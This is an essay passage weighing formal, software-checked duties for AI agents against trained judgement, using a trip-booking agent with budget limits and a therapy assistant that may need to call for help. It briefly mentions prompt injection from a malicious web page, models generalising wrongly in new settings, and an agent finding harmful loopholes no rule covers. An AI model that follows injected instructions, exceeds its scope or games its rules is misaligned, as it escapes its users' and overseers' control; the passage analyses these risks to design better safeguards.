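The October 2025 Spec requires strong permission for high-risk activities. It prohibits hacking, among other activities, unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. Under this rule, an unauthorised break-in is not even weakly permitted. This interpretation concerns only what the rules allow, not why the agent acted as it did.

Requiring express permission also has drawbacks, because the Spec forbids an agent to exceed its agreed scope even when doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. The therapy assistant could therefore call the emergency services only if its scope included such calls. If the developer forgot to authorise them, an assistant that followed its rules would leave the patient without help.

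### Formal duties or trained judgement?

Formal duties are most convincing where a violation would be serious and ordinary software can detect it. The 2025 Spec suggests recording an agent's scope in structured fields, such as the permitted tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. In its example of booking a trip to London, the agent has a budget of $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours. A guard can add up the prices and block any booking that exceeds the budget, even if the model is badly trained or a malicious web page has inserted instructions into its prompt. The traveller can see which limit blocked the booking and raise it. A designer can also check the limits for conflicts before the agent books anything.

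Training does not ensure that a language model will follow its duties. OpenAI acknowledges that training cannot cover every situation, and that a model may produce the right outputs for unintended reasons and then behave differently in a new setting. Similarly, a self-driving car could stop for pedestrians because it classifies them as red lights.

The case for trained judgement is that most requests to a general-purpose assistant raise possibilities the designer cannot list in advance. On the London trip, the traveller wants a hotel near Canary Wharf because she has meetings there. If the nearby hotels are full, one a short train ride away may suit her better than one that is closer on the map but across the river. A model that understands why she wants the hotel can choose sensibly or ask her.

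Judgement is also hard to remove from the formal part. GRACE's harm rule applies when harm is foreseeable. A patient who writes that an exam will kill him is probably not describing a plan, and the system has to recognise this to apply the rule correctly. In practice, a language model will probably interpret the message, and the Guard will enforce whatever duty follows from the model's interpretation.

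A guard also affects only an agent's actions, whereas training can affect its goals. An agent trained only to finish its task may find a harmful method that no rule covers, like the merchant who could cut down a forest by throwing away the wood after each tree. A model that had learned to care about the rule's purpose would have less reason to look for such a method.

OpenAI argues that more intelligent models will still need written rules, because intelligence does not settle which values should prevail in a conflict. If a model were told only to be helpful and safe, people would have nothing specific to debate or revise. This is a good argument for publishing rules, but they could be written in ordinary English. The argument for formal rules has to be that software can check them, and whether it can depends on the facts the rules use. A guard can verify a price far more reliably than a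 model can judge a traveller's priorities, but it has no comparable way to verify whether a patient is in danger.

For the therapy assistant, a modest formal duty might work better than a complete theory of when to override a patient's wishes. Whenever the rules on harm and wishes conflict, the assistant could be obliged to alert an on-call human therapist and keep talking to the patient until the therapist takes over. A model would still have to recognise the danger, but ordinary software could then check that the alert went out.
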